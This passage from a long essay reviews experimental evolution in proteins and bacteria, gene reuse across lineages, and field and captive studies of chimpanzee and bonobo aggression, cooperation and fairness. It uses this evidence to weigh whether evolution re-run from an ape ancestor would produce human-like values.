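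The cause was *epistasis*, which means that a mutation's effect depends on other genes or, as here, on other parts of the same gene. A mutation may weaken the protein's binding to NOXA only if a neighbouring part already has the right shape. To test for this, the team took sets of mutations that had produced the required binding in one starting protein and put them into the other starting proteins that had been selected for the same binding. Eleven of the 12 transfers failed, some because the mutations ruined binding to BID and others because they had no useful effect on binding to NOXA.

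Swapping mutations worked only between the two most closely related proteins, and only in one direction. Mutations that had succeeded in the younger protein also succeeded in its immediate ancestor, but the ancestor's mutations failed in the younger one. The set of mutations that could succeed had changed on almost every branch of the family, including branches where the protein's binding stayed the same. A lineage can therefore lose some evolutionary routes and gain others while appearing not to change.

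Epistasis also helps explain the differences between re-runs from the same protein. In all four re-runs from human MCL-1, one mutation became common and helped stop the protein binding NOXA. It had this effect only alongside other mutations, but any of several combinations was enough. Chance determined which combination appeared first.

Another part of the experiment showed that proteins with the same function can differ in what they can evolve next. The team selected for binding to NOXA but not BID, which had never evolved naturally in this family. Human MCL-1, which binds both, readily evolved this ability. Two versions of BCL-2 had also evolved to bind both by then, but their populations died out under the same selection. What the proteins could bind at the start would not have predicted this difference.

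The success of all 24 main re-runs is little evidence that evolution would have favoured the same binding outside the laboratory. The researchers chose functions that the family was known to be capable of and made the virus's reproduction depend on them. The results show that the function could evolve from every starting point under those conditions, which is a weaker claim than Conway Morris's.

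### Near and distant histories in whole bacteria

A bacterium has thousands of genes and many ways to improve, so its history might matter less than a single protein's. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared long-standing differences between bacteria with very recent ones. They began with four wild strains of *E. coli*, whose differences had built up in nature and represented deep history. To represent shallow history, they made three new versions of each strain, each with a different added mutation that had been beneficial in an earlier laboratory experiment. They then let three populations from each of the 16 founders (the four original strains and the 12 new versions) evolve on each of four foods for 2,000 generations, making 192 populations in all.

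At the end, each population competed for a day against its own ancestor. Chance had little effect. With one exception, populations with the same founder and food didn't differ by a statistically significant amount. On three of the four foods, deep history affected how much fitness improved. Shallow history mattered too, and on three of the foods the effect of an added mutation depended on which wild strain carried it, as expected with epistasis.

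Only the effects of shallow history followed a consistent pattern. Among versions of the same wild strain, those that began fitter tended to improve less in 15 of 16 comparisons, a pattern biologists call diminishing returns. When the team compared all the founders across the four wild strains, the pattern held on only one food. On the other three, fitter founders tended to improve slightly more.

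How closely the strains were related also did little to predict how much they would improve. The researchers tested 48 combinations of food, added mutation and measure of relatedness, and related strains improved by similar amounts in only three. Chance alone would produce two or three such results. But each test involved only four strains, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of relatedness.

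This is compatible with the protein experiment, where differences grew steadily with distance, because Xie and colleagues measured how different the mutations were, while Smith and colleagues measured how much fitness increased. More distant starting points can lead to increasingly different mutations without any regular trend in fitness gains. Likewise, elephants are more distant from humans than chimpanzees are, so we can expect a re-run from an elephant to involve more unfamiliar genetic changes, but we can't tell from that distance alone whether the resulting creatures would be kinder or crueller.

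### How often nature reuses the same genes

Laboratory re-runs cover tens of thousands of generations at most, but wild species have been evolving similar traits for millions of years. In *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, Conte, Arnegard and colleagues (2012) asked how often separate lineages use the same genes to evolve similar traits. Their search found 1,612 publications, of which 25 met their conditions. One condition was that researchers had known about the repeated trait before they identified the genes, because otherwise the sample would favour cases where the lineages used the same genes.

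To measure reuse, the team calculated *proportional similarity* (PS). Suppose fish in two lakes have independently lost their armour, and researchers have estimated how much of the loss is due to each gene. For each gene, they take the smaller of its shares in the two lakes, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and add up the results:

PS = Σ min(p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>)

| Gene | Share of the change in lake 1 | Share in lake 2 | Smaller share |
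|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | PS = 0.6 |

In this invented case, 60% of the genetic basis is the same in both lakes. PS would be 1 if the same genes had contributed in the same proportions, and 0 if the fish had no relevant genes in common.

Among the real cases, PS averaged 0.32 in studies that crossed animals or plants and searched their whole genomes, and 0.55 in studies that checked only genes researchers already suspected. The second method may exaggerate reuse, because it can miss other genes that differ, and researchers may not publish when the suspected gene is irrelevant. Even 0.32 is high considering how many genes can affect a trait. We would expect that value if only about three genes were available and each was equally likely to be used.

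Reuse was also less likely the longer ago the common ancestor lived. For recent ancestors, the estimated probability was about 0.8 by either method. For ancestors that lived about 100 million years ago, near the older end of the range of dates for early placental mammals, it was about 0.1 in the crossing studies and 0.4 in the studies of suspected genes. The decline was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04 in a one-sided test), and there were few cases.

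*Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation* (Chaturvedi, Digumarthi and Setia, 2025), a more recent review, also concludes that reuse falls as lineages diverge. It distinguishes reuse of a gene from reuse of an allele, a particular version of a gene. Two populations may change the same gene through separate mutations, or they may use the same allele because both inherited it from their ancestor or one acquired it from the other by interbreeding. Closely related populations often share useful alleles, which makes their evolution more repeatable.

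Lenski's bacteria lacked this advantage, since they began as copies of one cell and had to wait for new mutations. A re-run from the ancestor of humans and chimpanzees would begin with that population's great genetic variety. If alleles useful for social behaviour were already common in it, different re-runs would probably draw on many of the same ones, and their outcomes might be more alike than the citrate experiment suggests. But the advantage lasts only as long as selection can use the variety present at the start, because anything that requires a new mutation again depends on chance.

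Gene reuse also depends on how many genes affect a trait. Most known cases involve simple traits, in which one or a few genes have large effects. When hundreds of genes each have a small effect, many combinations can produce the same result, so Chaturvedi and colleagues expect less repetition at the genetic level. Social behaviour probably depends on many genes with small effects. Two lineages might therefore become equally sociable while sharing hardly any genetic changes, so a low rate of gene reuse would not mean that sociability was unlikely to evolve again.

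PS leaves this last question open, because Conte and colleagues included only traits that had already evolved more than once. Lizards give some evidence about how often traits recur. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, *Anolis* lizards evolved much the same set of body types, each suited to a different part of the habitat. As Blount recounts, Losos and colleagues found that these types had evolved separately on each island. Day geckos spread through a group of Indian Ocean islands where conditions seem very similar, but they evolved different body types and divided up the habitat differently. Evolution was repeatable among lizards with one kind of ancestor and took another course among those with a different kind, though unnoticed differences between the two groups of islands may also have played a part.

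### Whether a value is more like a function or a mechanism

In the protein experiment, every re-run evolved the function being selected for, but the mutations that produced it rarely recurred. Blount, Lenski and Losos found a broadly similar pattern when they surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations in the same conditions usually became fitter to a similar degree, but they differed more in their other traits and even more in their genes. The experiments were too varied to combine in a formal statistical analysis.

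There are exceptions in both directions. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) reports that history affected viruses' genes but not their traits. But *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) reports that both genes and traits depended on the bacteria's genetic background. Eleven populations never acquired citrate use, a valuable function. At most, the evidence supports the claim that selected functions recur more reliably than the mechanisms behind them, especially from similar starting points.

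Whether this is encouraging depends on whether values are more like functions or mechanisms. Natural selection favours a mother feeding her infant because it keeps the infant alive. She might do it out of affection, because the infant's crying distresses her, or because her group punishes neglect. Her motive is therefore one of several mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour. But it is also more like a function when compared with her genes, because many genetic changes could give rise to affection. A re-run of evolution might easily reproduce the feeding but almost never the same genes, and the experiments don't show whether her motive would recur as readily as the feeding or as rarely as the genes.

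The same motives would be likely to evolve again if only a few worked well. Conte and colleagues' results show that the same mechanism sometimes evolves repeatedly when there are few good alternatives. Affection might be one of the few motives that keep a parent attentive through years of tiring care with no immediate reward. Fear of punishment, for example, would fail whenever nobody was watching. If few other motives would work, selection for long parental care would tend to produce something like affection from many starting points, even though the genes would differ.

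If many motives work about equally well, the starting point and chance would decide which one evolved, as they did with mutations in the protein experiment. Creatures with different motives might then be hard to tell apart until their circumstances changed. In a simple parallel, Lenski's populations had become similarly fit on glucose after 2,000 generations of growing on it. But Blount reports that the changes in their fitness on maltose and lactose, which they had never encountered in the experiment, varied about a hundred times as much. Selection had made the populations alike only in the conditions where it acted. Similarly, creatures from two re-runs might be equally good neighbours in a small band of foragers but act very differently once they had great power or no longer needed one another.

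Bacteria and proteins can't show which of these possibilities is right. Neither has motives, so the experiments have no equivalent of two creatures doing the same thing for different reasons. The researchers also decided in advance what selection would favour. In a re-run of human evolution, sharing food or keeping promises might not increase the number of surviving offspring. That would depend on the climate, the food supply and the behaviour of other creatures. Their behaviour would also be evolving, whereas Lenski's bacteria receive the same liquid every day.

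The length of the experiments is less of a problem than it may seem. If a human generation lasts 25 years, the 65,000 generations of Lenski's experiment that Blount, Lenski and Losos reviewed correspond to about 1.6 million years of human evolution. But none of the experiments involves a social animal whose motives researchers can test.

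## Reading the evidence from chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest natural equivalent to re-running evolution from an ape ancestor. Their lineages split around two million years ago, according to the University of Minnesota, and the Congo River now separates them. Biologists have observed wild communities of both species for decades. Comparing them can therefore help show how much social behaviour changes when the same ancestors evolve twice, which bacteria and proteins could not show.

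As an experiment, the separation of chimpanzees and bonobos by a river is flawed because each side has only one outcome and conditions on the two sides differ. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, ran each of their starting proteins four times under controlled selection. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) lists the differences in conditions that researchers usually cite. Bonobos have more plentiful and more evenly spread food, no gorillas competing with them for it, and less danger from predators. Any contrast between the species may therefore come from their surroundings, from chance or from both. Comparing them can still show how much can change in two million years, about a third of the time since the human lineage split from theirs.

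### Killing

Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*, pooled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. Summed across communities, the records covered 426 years of observation for chimpanzees and 92 for bonobos. The chimpanzee records contained 152 killings, of which observers saw 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. The bonobo records contained one suspected killing.

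The size of the contrast with bonobos depends on which chimpanzees are compared. In Wilson and colleagues' statistical model, eastern chimpanzees killed about 30 times as often as bonobos per year of observation. Western chimpanzees killed only about twice as often, too small a difference to rule out chance. At the eastern rate, observers would have recorded about 30 killings in their 92 years with bonobos, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Eastern and western chimpanzees are one species and share a more recent ancestor with each other than with bonobos. So either the willingness to kill rivals or the conditions that bring it out can apparently change a great deal in less time than has passed since chimpanzees and bonobos split.

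Males made up 92% of the attackers that observers could count. Of the 99 victims in observed and inferred cases, 62 belonged to another community, although chimpanzees rarely meet outsiders. In attacks between communities, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders eight to one. Wilson and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees kill to remove rivals when the risk is low.

They also tested the competing explanation, that people cause the killing by feeding chimpanzees, clearing forest or bringing disease. A model based on the number of males and the density of the population had 6.8 times as much support as one based on human disturbance. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody had fed the chimpanzees. Observers recorded no killings at Bossou, the site that people had altered most. A commentary published by ProSocial World disputes the conclusion, arguing that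 chimpanzees who live near people adapt to lost habitat, crops and poaching in ways that depend on the history of each place. A single disturbance score per site could well leave out those histories.

The estimated effects of the number of males and population density also changed when Wilson and colleagues added the suspected killings or the bonobos. This makes the role of particular community features less certain than the finding that eastern chimpanzees kill more. Two of the four bonobo communities lived at high densities, but all four together had only one suspected killing, so crowding alone doesn't seem to make bonobos kill.

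The best-documented case of chimpanzees attacking others they knew has since come from Ngogo. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30 years of observations of what had been the largest known chimpanzee community. The community began to polarise in 2015 and had become two distinct groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of one group made 24 attacks on the other and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, the attackers came from the smaller group, which had 83 members against 107. The split followed the deaths of several males who may have linked the two halves. Until then, members of both halves had embraced one another before facing outsiders together. These chimpanzees were loyal to whoever belonged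 to their group at the time, and years of companionship did not protect former members from attack.

"Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't," the anthropologist Brian Hare told The New York Times (2024). Two later reports cast doubt on the claim about bonobos. Live Science's *'A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet'* describes how five females at LuiKotale, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, attacked a male called Hugo for about half an hour in February 2025. He lost several toes and part of an ear. Two days earlier, a researcher had seen him try to grab one attacker's infant. Pashchevskaya, Kjærland and colleagues (2025) add in *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* that bystanders, including some of his close maternal relatives, did not help him.

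Hugo walked away and had not reappeared when the report came out. Pashchevskaya is sure he died, but the primatologist Nahoko Tokuyama has known missing males to return after several months. The other report, *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (2026), concerns a meeting between groups, a setting in which earlier writers had thought bonobos never killed. It still describes intense aggression as rarer in bonobos than in chimpanzees. On this evidence, bonobos are probably capable of killing but very seldom do it.

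### Everyday aggression

Killing is uncommon even among chimpanzees, and the two species compare differently when ordinary fights are counted. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared males from three bonobo communities at Kokolopori, also in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with males from two chimpanzee communities at Gombe in Tanzania. An observer followed one male at a time and recorded every aggressive act he committed or received, from a charge to a bite.

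| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Males followed | 12 | 14 |
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive acts | 521 | 654 |
| Share between males | 81% | 66% |
| Share by males against females | 3% | 32% |
| Share by females against males | 16% | 2% |
| Attacks by the followed male in which he had male allies | 1% | 13% |

The bonobos took part in 2.8 times as many aggressive acts per hour as the chimpanzees, and in 3.0 times as many involving physical contact. They hardly ever attacked females, though females often attacked them.

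Mouginot and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees fight less often because their fights are more dangerous. A male chimpanzee who starts a fight may find himself facing his opponent's allies, and he may also need that opponent's help to defend the territory. The Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of animal contests, makes the argument precise. Two animals want a prize worth *V*. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that costs *C*, while a dove backs down if attacked. When an injury costs more than the prize is worth, the population settles at a mixture in which

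share of hawks = *V* / *C*

If the prize is worth 2 and an injured animal loses 4, animals play hawk half the time. If allies arrive and raise the loss from injury to 10, they play hawk a fifth of the time, although they want the prize just as much. A count of fights is therefore a poor measure of how aggressive an animal's motives are.

In both species, more aggressive males also mated more often with females who were near ovulation, though in bonobos this link was clear only for aggression with physical contact. Earlier paternity data from Kokolopori showed that the two males with the highest rates of contact aggression had fathered 80% of the offspring sired by the bonobo males in the study. Natural selection does not seem to have been making these males gentler in general, and Hare accepted in the same New York Times article that his theory of bonobo evolution needs refinement.

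Five communities are a small sample, and a comparison of two other sites found the opposite. Bryon and colleagues report that Shibata and Furuichi, who studied one group of each species, found more contact aggression among male chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda than among male bonobos at Wamba. To get a larger sample, Bryon and colleagues gathered records on 9 groups of chimpanzees (101 animals) and 13 groups of bonobos (88 animals) in European zoos. Across 3,243 aggressive acts, they found no overall difference between the species, although the statistical support for equality was only weak to moderate. The species again differed in how they treated the sexes, with female bonobos directing more aggression at males than female chimpanzees did.

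Aggression varied far more among zoo groups of the same species than between the two species. By the model's estimates, the most aggressive bonobo group had about eight times the rate of the least aggressive one, and the most aggressive chimpanzee group had about three and a half times the rate of the least. A researcher who compared only one group of each species could have reached almost any conclusion about which was more aggressive. Zoo apes also receive regular meals and never meet hostile neighbours, so these records have little bearing on killing.

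Female bonobos are smaller than males but often outrank them, largely because they support each other. The Max Planck Society's *Female bonobos keep males in check with solidarity* (2025) reports that 85% of observed female alliances targeted males. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three explanations for the females' status: that winning one conflict makes winning the next more likely, that their status depends on how intensely males compete for mates, and that females gain power through alliances. National Geographic reports that the more the females in the study backed one another, the more of their individual fights they won and the higher they rose in rank, and that the extent of their cooperation differed among all six communities. The balance of power between the sexes therefore differs considerably between chimpanzees and bonobos, which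 have much the same body plan, and it also varies among bonobos.

### Relations with neighbouring groups

Encounters between chimpanzee communities are usually hostile. Samuni and Surbeck (2023), in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, followed two bonobo groups at Kokolopori for two years and found that they often cooperated. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that the groups met nearly 100 times and spent 20% of the period together, sometimes for weeks on end. Of the more than 3,700 grooming bouts it reports, 10% were between members of different groups, as were 6% of food shares and 15% of the alliances that bonobos formed to attack a third animal.

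Only 14% of the bonobos who shared food with a member of the other group got food back from that partner during the study. Continuing to share without getting anything back suggests a motive other than repayment, as does giving in the dictator game. But the partner could also have repaid the food with grooming or support in a fight, or after the study ended. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review of ape cooperation, finds only isolated observations to support the idea that bonobos share food to get favours back.

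The bonobos did not show impartial concern. Those who cooperated most within their own group sought out similarly cooperative bonobos in the other group, and some of what they did together was attack other individuals. Samuni, Langergraber and Surbeck (2022), in *Characterization of Pan social systems reveals in-group/out-group distinction and out-group tolerance*, found that bonobos tolerate outsiders but still distinguish their own group from others. Meetings between groups also raise aggression and levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, in bonobos, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022).

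Oxytocin is involved in bonding and cooperation in both species, so researchers might expect it to rise when bonobos are friendly to outsiders. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* (2025) reports no such rise when groups met with mild conflict and high tolerance. Friendliness to neighbours may therefore have a different basis from affection for companions. But one hormone isn't enough to identify a motive, and the result fits equally well with bonobos simply feeling little threat.

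Shinya Yamamoto, a psychologist who studies apes, told Science News that bonobo groups elsewhere differ in how much they mix with their neighbours, and that the two groups at Kokolopori may have learned to be unusually sociable over the generations. Other primates also tolerate their neighbours. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* (2026) cites a survey by Grueter and Pozzi that found tolerant or friendly meetings between groups in 68 primate species, and western and mountain gorillas are among the primates whose groups meet peacefully. Most of these cases involve less cooperation than the bonobos' sharing and alliances, but they make it harder to assume that apes were originally hostile to their neighbours.

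### Sharing, helping and fairness

Researchers working with captive apes can control who gains from an act, which field observers cannot, but their results depend heavily on details of the task. In 2007, Hare and colleagues gave pairs of apes a tray of food that came within reach only if both animals pulled. *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?* reports a later version of the test, with 53 pairs of chimpanzees and 9 pairs of bonobos. The two species cooperated equally often when the food was spread out, but the bonobos cooperated more when it was in one heap that a single animal could seize.

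A researcher who had used only spread-out food would have found no difference between the species, and one who had used only the heap might have called bonobos the better cooperators. *The founder sociality hypothesis* (2021) explains that dominant chimpanzees often try to take the whole heap, so their partners lose interest in helping. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees paired with a partner they tolerated well performed more like bonobos. Chimpanzees evidently can cooperate but often lack a partner who will let them eat. It is less clear whether bonobos are also more willing to hand food over. After succeeding with the heap, two of the nine bonobo pairs and four of the 53 chimpanzee pairs shared at least once, and with so few bonobos the difference could be due to chance.

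*Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* (2021) describes a helping test with six pairs of each species. One ape held tools, and the other needed a particular one to get food. In one version the helper gained nothing by passing the tool, and in the other it earned food as well. Pairs of female bonobos sometimes passed the tool without a reward and did so consistently when there was one. The chimpanzees almost never passed it in either version. A purely selfish chimpanzee should have helped when helping earned it food, so selfishness can't be the whole explanation. The chimpanzees may not have understood what their partner needed, in which case the test is weak evidence about whether they cared.

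Fairness has produced the sharpest disagreement. In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) adapted the bargaining game that Henrich and colleagues had run in fifteen human societies. A proposer chose between two trays, each holding a fixed division of ten raisins, and pulled one halfway. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, so that both received their shares, or leave it, so that neither got anything. Proposers often chose eight raisins for themselves and two for their partner when they could have chosen five each. Responders nearly always accepted, and refused much more often only when they were offered nothing.

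Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, reached the opposite conclusion with six chimpanzees. The proposer chose between a token that split six pieces of food equally and one that gave the proposer five pieces and its partner one. The partner had to pass the chosen token to the experimenter before either could eat. Proposers chose the equal token more often when they needed the partner's help than when the partner was passive, and young children did the same.

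The two designs differ in ways that could matter. Tokens hide the food, so a chimpanzee can choose fairly without turning away from a visible pile of raisins. Chimpanzees also have to be trained to use tokens, and they may learn which token goes with a smooth exchange. No partner in the later experiment ever refused, so the proposers had no experience of losing food through a selfish choice, and it is unclear what loss they would have been trying to avoid. Even if they chose equal splits to keep the partner willing, that would show strategic skill rather than a liking for fairness, the same doubt that the Sangu farmers' offers raised.

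Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues (2012) extended the comparison to bonobos in *Theft in an Ultimatum Game*. They found both species insensitive to unfairness, since responders accepted offers regardless of how they compared with the partner's share. People don't always refuse unfair offers either. The Tsimane refused none, so by that measure alone they would look like chimpanzees. The experiments are some evidence that neither ape will give up a low offer to punish the partner, but they leave open whether either species minds receiving one.

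### Patience and risk

Human-like values include patience and willingness to gamble as well as kindness. These two traits affect what kind of future a creature builds, and close relatives differ in both. Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, offered apes two pieces of food immediately or six pieces later, and adjusted the delay until each animal chose the two options about equally often. Chimpanzees would wait about two minutes for the larger reward, and bonobos a little over one minute.

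In a second experiment, chimpanzees waited two minutes for the larger amount of food in about 70% of trials, while human adults given a similar choice waited in about 20%. In the same study, people were more patient when the reward was money. An animal's patience with food is therefore weak evidence of whether its attitude to the future is human-like.

*A Fruit in the Hand or Two in the Bush?* (Heilbronner, Rosati and colleagues, 2008) measured attitudes to risk in five chimpanzees and five bonobos. The animals chose between a bowl that always held four pieces of fruit and one that held either one or seven, with equal probability. Both bowls averaged four pieces, so an animal interested only in the long-run total would have no reason to prefer either. The chimpanzees chose the gamble about 64% of the time and the bonobos about 28%.

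Both teams linked the results to diet. Wild chimpanzees depend more on foods that take time to obtain or that may not be there, while bonobos can fall back on plants that are easy to find. If this is right, two million years of different diets were enough to alter preferences that have nothing to do with morality. But ten captive animals can't represent two species, and individual upbringing might account for some of the difference.

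### Differences that need no genetic change

A behavioral difference between two groups of apes need not have evolved. Rawlings, van Leeuwen and Davila-Ross (2023) found in *Chimpanzee communities differ in their inter- and intrasexual social relationships* that communities vary in how their members relate to one another, both within and between the sexes. Within a few years, the Ngogo chimpanzees went from one cohesive community to rival groups in lethal conflict, far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

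*A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes a troop in Kenya that became more peaceful after its most aggressive males died. These males used to fight a neighbouring troop for scraps at a tourist lodge's rubbish dump, and in the mid-1980s they caught tuberculosis from infected meat there. The surviving males had been less aggressive and got on better with the females. After the deaths, high-ranking males harassed low-ranking ones less than in a comparison troop, and males and females groomed each other more.

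The surviving males could have explained this at first, but the troop was still unusually peaceful in 1993, when none of them remained. Male baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence, so every adult male by then had come from elsewhere. The troop's low-ranking males also lacked the physical signs of stress that are typical of their rank. Sapolsky and Share could not establish how newcomers came to behave peacefully. The resident females became friendly to them sooner than females in other troops did, and males treated this way may simply behave better.

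The baboons show that the same genes can support quite different societies, so the designer of a re-run could get the ancestry right and still end up with an unwelcome result. They also show that a harsh society can soften without any evolution, which makes an imperfect starting point less hopeless. However, this evidence comes from a single troop, whose peacefulness began with an accident that killed many of its males.

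Learning could also explain some of the differences between chimpanzees and bonobos. The differences in aggression between the sexes persisted in many zoo groups that lived under broadly similar conditions, so local ecology alone is unlikely to produce them. Inherited dispositions and customs that apes pass on within their groups both remain possible explanations. A decisive test would be to raise infants of each species among the other, but researchers are unlikely to get the animals or the ethical approval.

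### Traits that persisted and traits that changed

Comparing both apes with humans helps separate what the shared ancestor probably had from what changed later, but new evidence can alter the conclusions. In AFP's *Good neighbors* (2023), the anthropologist Joan Silk notes that chimpanzees seem closer to humans than bonobos do in some ways, since they hunt and use tools more often and their males form strong bonds. Newer evidence has narrowed the apparent gap in hunting. *Woman the hunter, bonobo style* (Hawks 2026) discusses ten years of records from two bonobo groups at LuiKotale, which include 415 successful hunts. That is about one for every ten days of observation, a higher rate than at some chimpanzee sites but somewhat lower than at the busiest, where chimpanzees make a kill each week. Female bonobos did most of the hunting, whereas males do most of it in most chimpanzee groups.

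| Found in | Trait | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All three species | Lasting bonds, food sharing and alliances within the group | The motives may differ |
| All three species | A distinction between one's own group and outsiders | Its consequences range from grooming to killing |
| All three species | Competition among males for rank and mates | Rates vary widely between groups |
| All three species | Hunting for meat | Males lead in most chimpanzee groups, females in bonobos |
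| Chimpanzees and humans | Repeated killing of neighbours by groups of males | Much rarer in western than in eastern chimpanzees |
| Chimpanzees and humans | Strong male alliances and frequent use of tools | A difference of degree from bonobos |
| Bonobos and humans | Regular sharing and alliances with members of other groups | Detailed figures come from two bonobo groups |
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | Acceptance of almost any offer above zero in ultimatum games | Few animals; some human societies also refuse little |
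| Chimpanzees but not bonobos | Preference for a gamble over an equal sure reward | Ten animals; human choices vary with the task |
| Bonobos only | Female alliances that routinely keep males in check | Their strength differs among communities |
| Humans only | Cooperation among thousands of strangers under spoken rules | Depends on language, which no ape has |

The traits in the first four rows probably evolved before the human line separated. Each could have evolved independently in three lineages, but inheritance from one sociable ancestor is the simpler explanation. Chimpanzees and bonobos have both kept all of these traits through two million years on opposite sides of the Congo River.

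Dealings with neighbours and the balance of power between the sexes did change in that time. Where chimpanzees and bonobos differ, comparing them can't show what their ancestor was like. Michael Wilson, who worked on both field studies of aggression, told the University of Minnesota that "our ancestor was probably really different from bonobos or chimpanzees or humans." Peaceful meetings between gorilla groups hint that chimpanzees may have become more hostile rather than bonobos more tolerant, but gorillas have evolved separately for even longer and their groups are organised differently.

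We can also learn very little from two outcomes about how often a re-run would go each way. If we start by treating every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after one tolerant outcome and one hostile one, our best estimate is that half of re-runs from the ape ancestor would produce creatures tolerant of their neighbours. But the 95% probability range for the true proportion is about 0.09 to 0.91. Even that calculation treats the two species as clear-cut cases from the same conditions, which they are not.

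Chimpanzees and bonobos, humanity's two closest living relatives, both kept affection and loyalty within the group, so a successor bred from apes under Kwa's plan would probably have these traits too. The two species differ most in how they treat outsiders, and that trait would decide how such a successor dealt with humans.

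## Judging whether an ape ancestor would take the human path again

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees gave rise to humans, but also to chimpanzees and bonobos. Whether evolution starting again from that ancestor would produce human-like values depends on what the ancestor was already like and on whether the conditions that later changed the human line would arise again.

### The common ancestor

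Palaeontologists have few informative fossils from around the time of the split, so most ideas about the ancestor come from comparing its living descendants. Behaviour long seemed to favour a chimpanzee-like ancestor. As *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* recounts, field studies had found by the 1980s that chimpanzees, like humans but unlike gorillas, hunt, share meat, make tools and sometimes kill their neighbours. Around the same time, geneticists were showing that chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas, so inheritance from a shared ancestor seemed the obvious explanation for these similarities. But bonobos, which are just as closely related to humans, very rarely kill each other.

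Diogo, Molnar and Wood (2017), in *Bonobo anatomy reveals stasis and mosaicism in chimpanzee evolution*, compared more than 120 muscles of the head, neck and forelimbs and found no changes in the bonobo line since it separated from chimpanzees. They concluded that bonobos are a better model of the ancestor than chimpanzees are in these muscles. However, behaviour can change while muscles stay the same, and evidence from other parts of the body is inconclusive. Morimoto, Nakatsukasa and colleagues (2018), in *Femoral ontogeny in humans and great apes*, found that the thigh bones of chimpanzees and gorillas grow in different ways although the two apes move alike. Their similar ways of moving may therefore have evolved separately, in which case the ancestor need not have resembled either.

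Even "bonobo-like" is a loose description. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, by van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues, rejects a simple division between tolerant bonobos and intolerant chimpanzees, because groups of the same species differ in how peacefully they feed together.

A re-run would still have a better start with a bonobo-like ancestor. In an experiment in *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups*, a bonobo could leave a toy, climb two metres and pull out a pin to drop a piece of apple for an unfamiliar bonobo from another group. Creatures that began with this willingness to help strangers would have less to evolve before they cared about outsiders.

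But if the ancestor was bonobo-like, chimpanzees and humans probably each evolved group killing of neighbours, and a habit that appeared in two of three lineages might well appear again. If the ancestor was chimpanzee-like, bonobos and humans each evolved friendly dealings with outsiders, so friendliness would be more likely to recur. In both cases, the later changes partly offset the effect of the ancestor's temperament, so discovering that temperament might change the estimate less than one would expect.

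### Shared care of infants

Among other living apes, mothers look after their infants almost alone. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that human fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of childcare after early infancy, averaged across many cultures. The cooperative breeding hypothesis holds that shared childcare changed human motives. Helpers who look for chances to feed an infant keep more infants alive than helpers who wait for a signal, so selection would favour unprompted giving, which could then extend to other companions.

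Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. They placed a board outside the cage with a handle at one end and a treat more than two arms' lengths away. An animal that pulled the handle brought the treat within its companions' reach but could not take it itself, and the board slid back when the animal let go. The team ran five sessions of 70 trials and scored how often animals delivered food in the last two sessions, after they had had plenty of time to learn that pulling earned them nothing.

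Lion tamarins, small monkeys that raise their young together, delivered food in 98.6% of the trials in one session, compared with 12% of trials for chimpanzees. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* (2022), Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues later gave the test to a group of bonobos, which delivered food in only 8 of 350 trials. Young animals made all eight deliveries.

Burkart and colleagues compared shared care with other explanations using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as a model fits the data more closely and rises with the model's complexity. Lower scores are better, and a model that scores Δ points below another has *e*<sup>Δ/2</sup> times as much support.

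| Explanation tested | Points behind shared care, without humans | With humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance around food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds among females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds among males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

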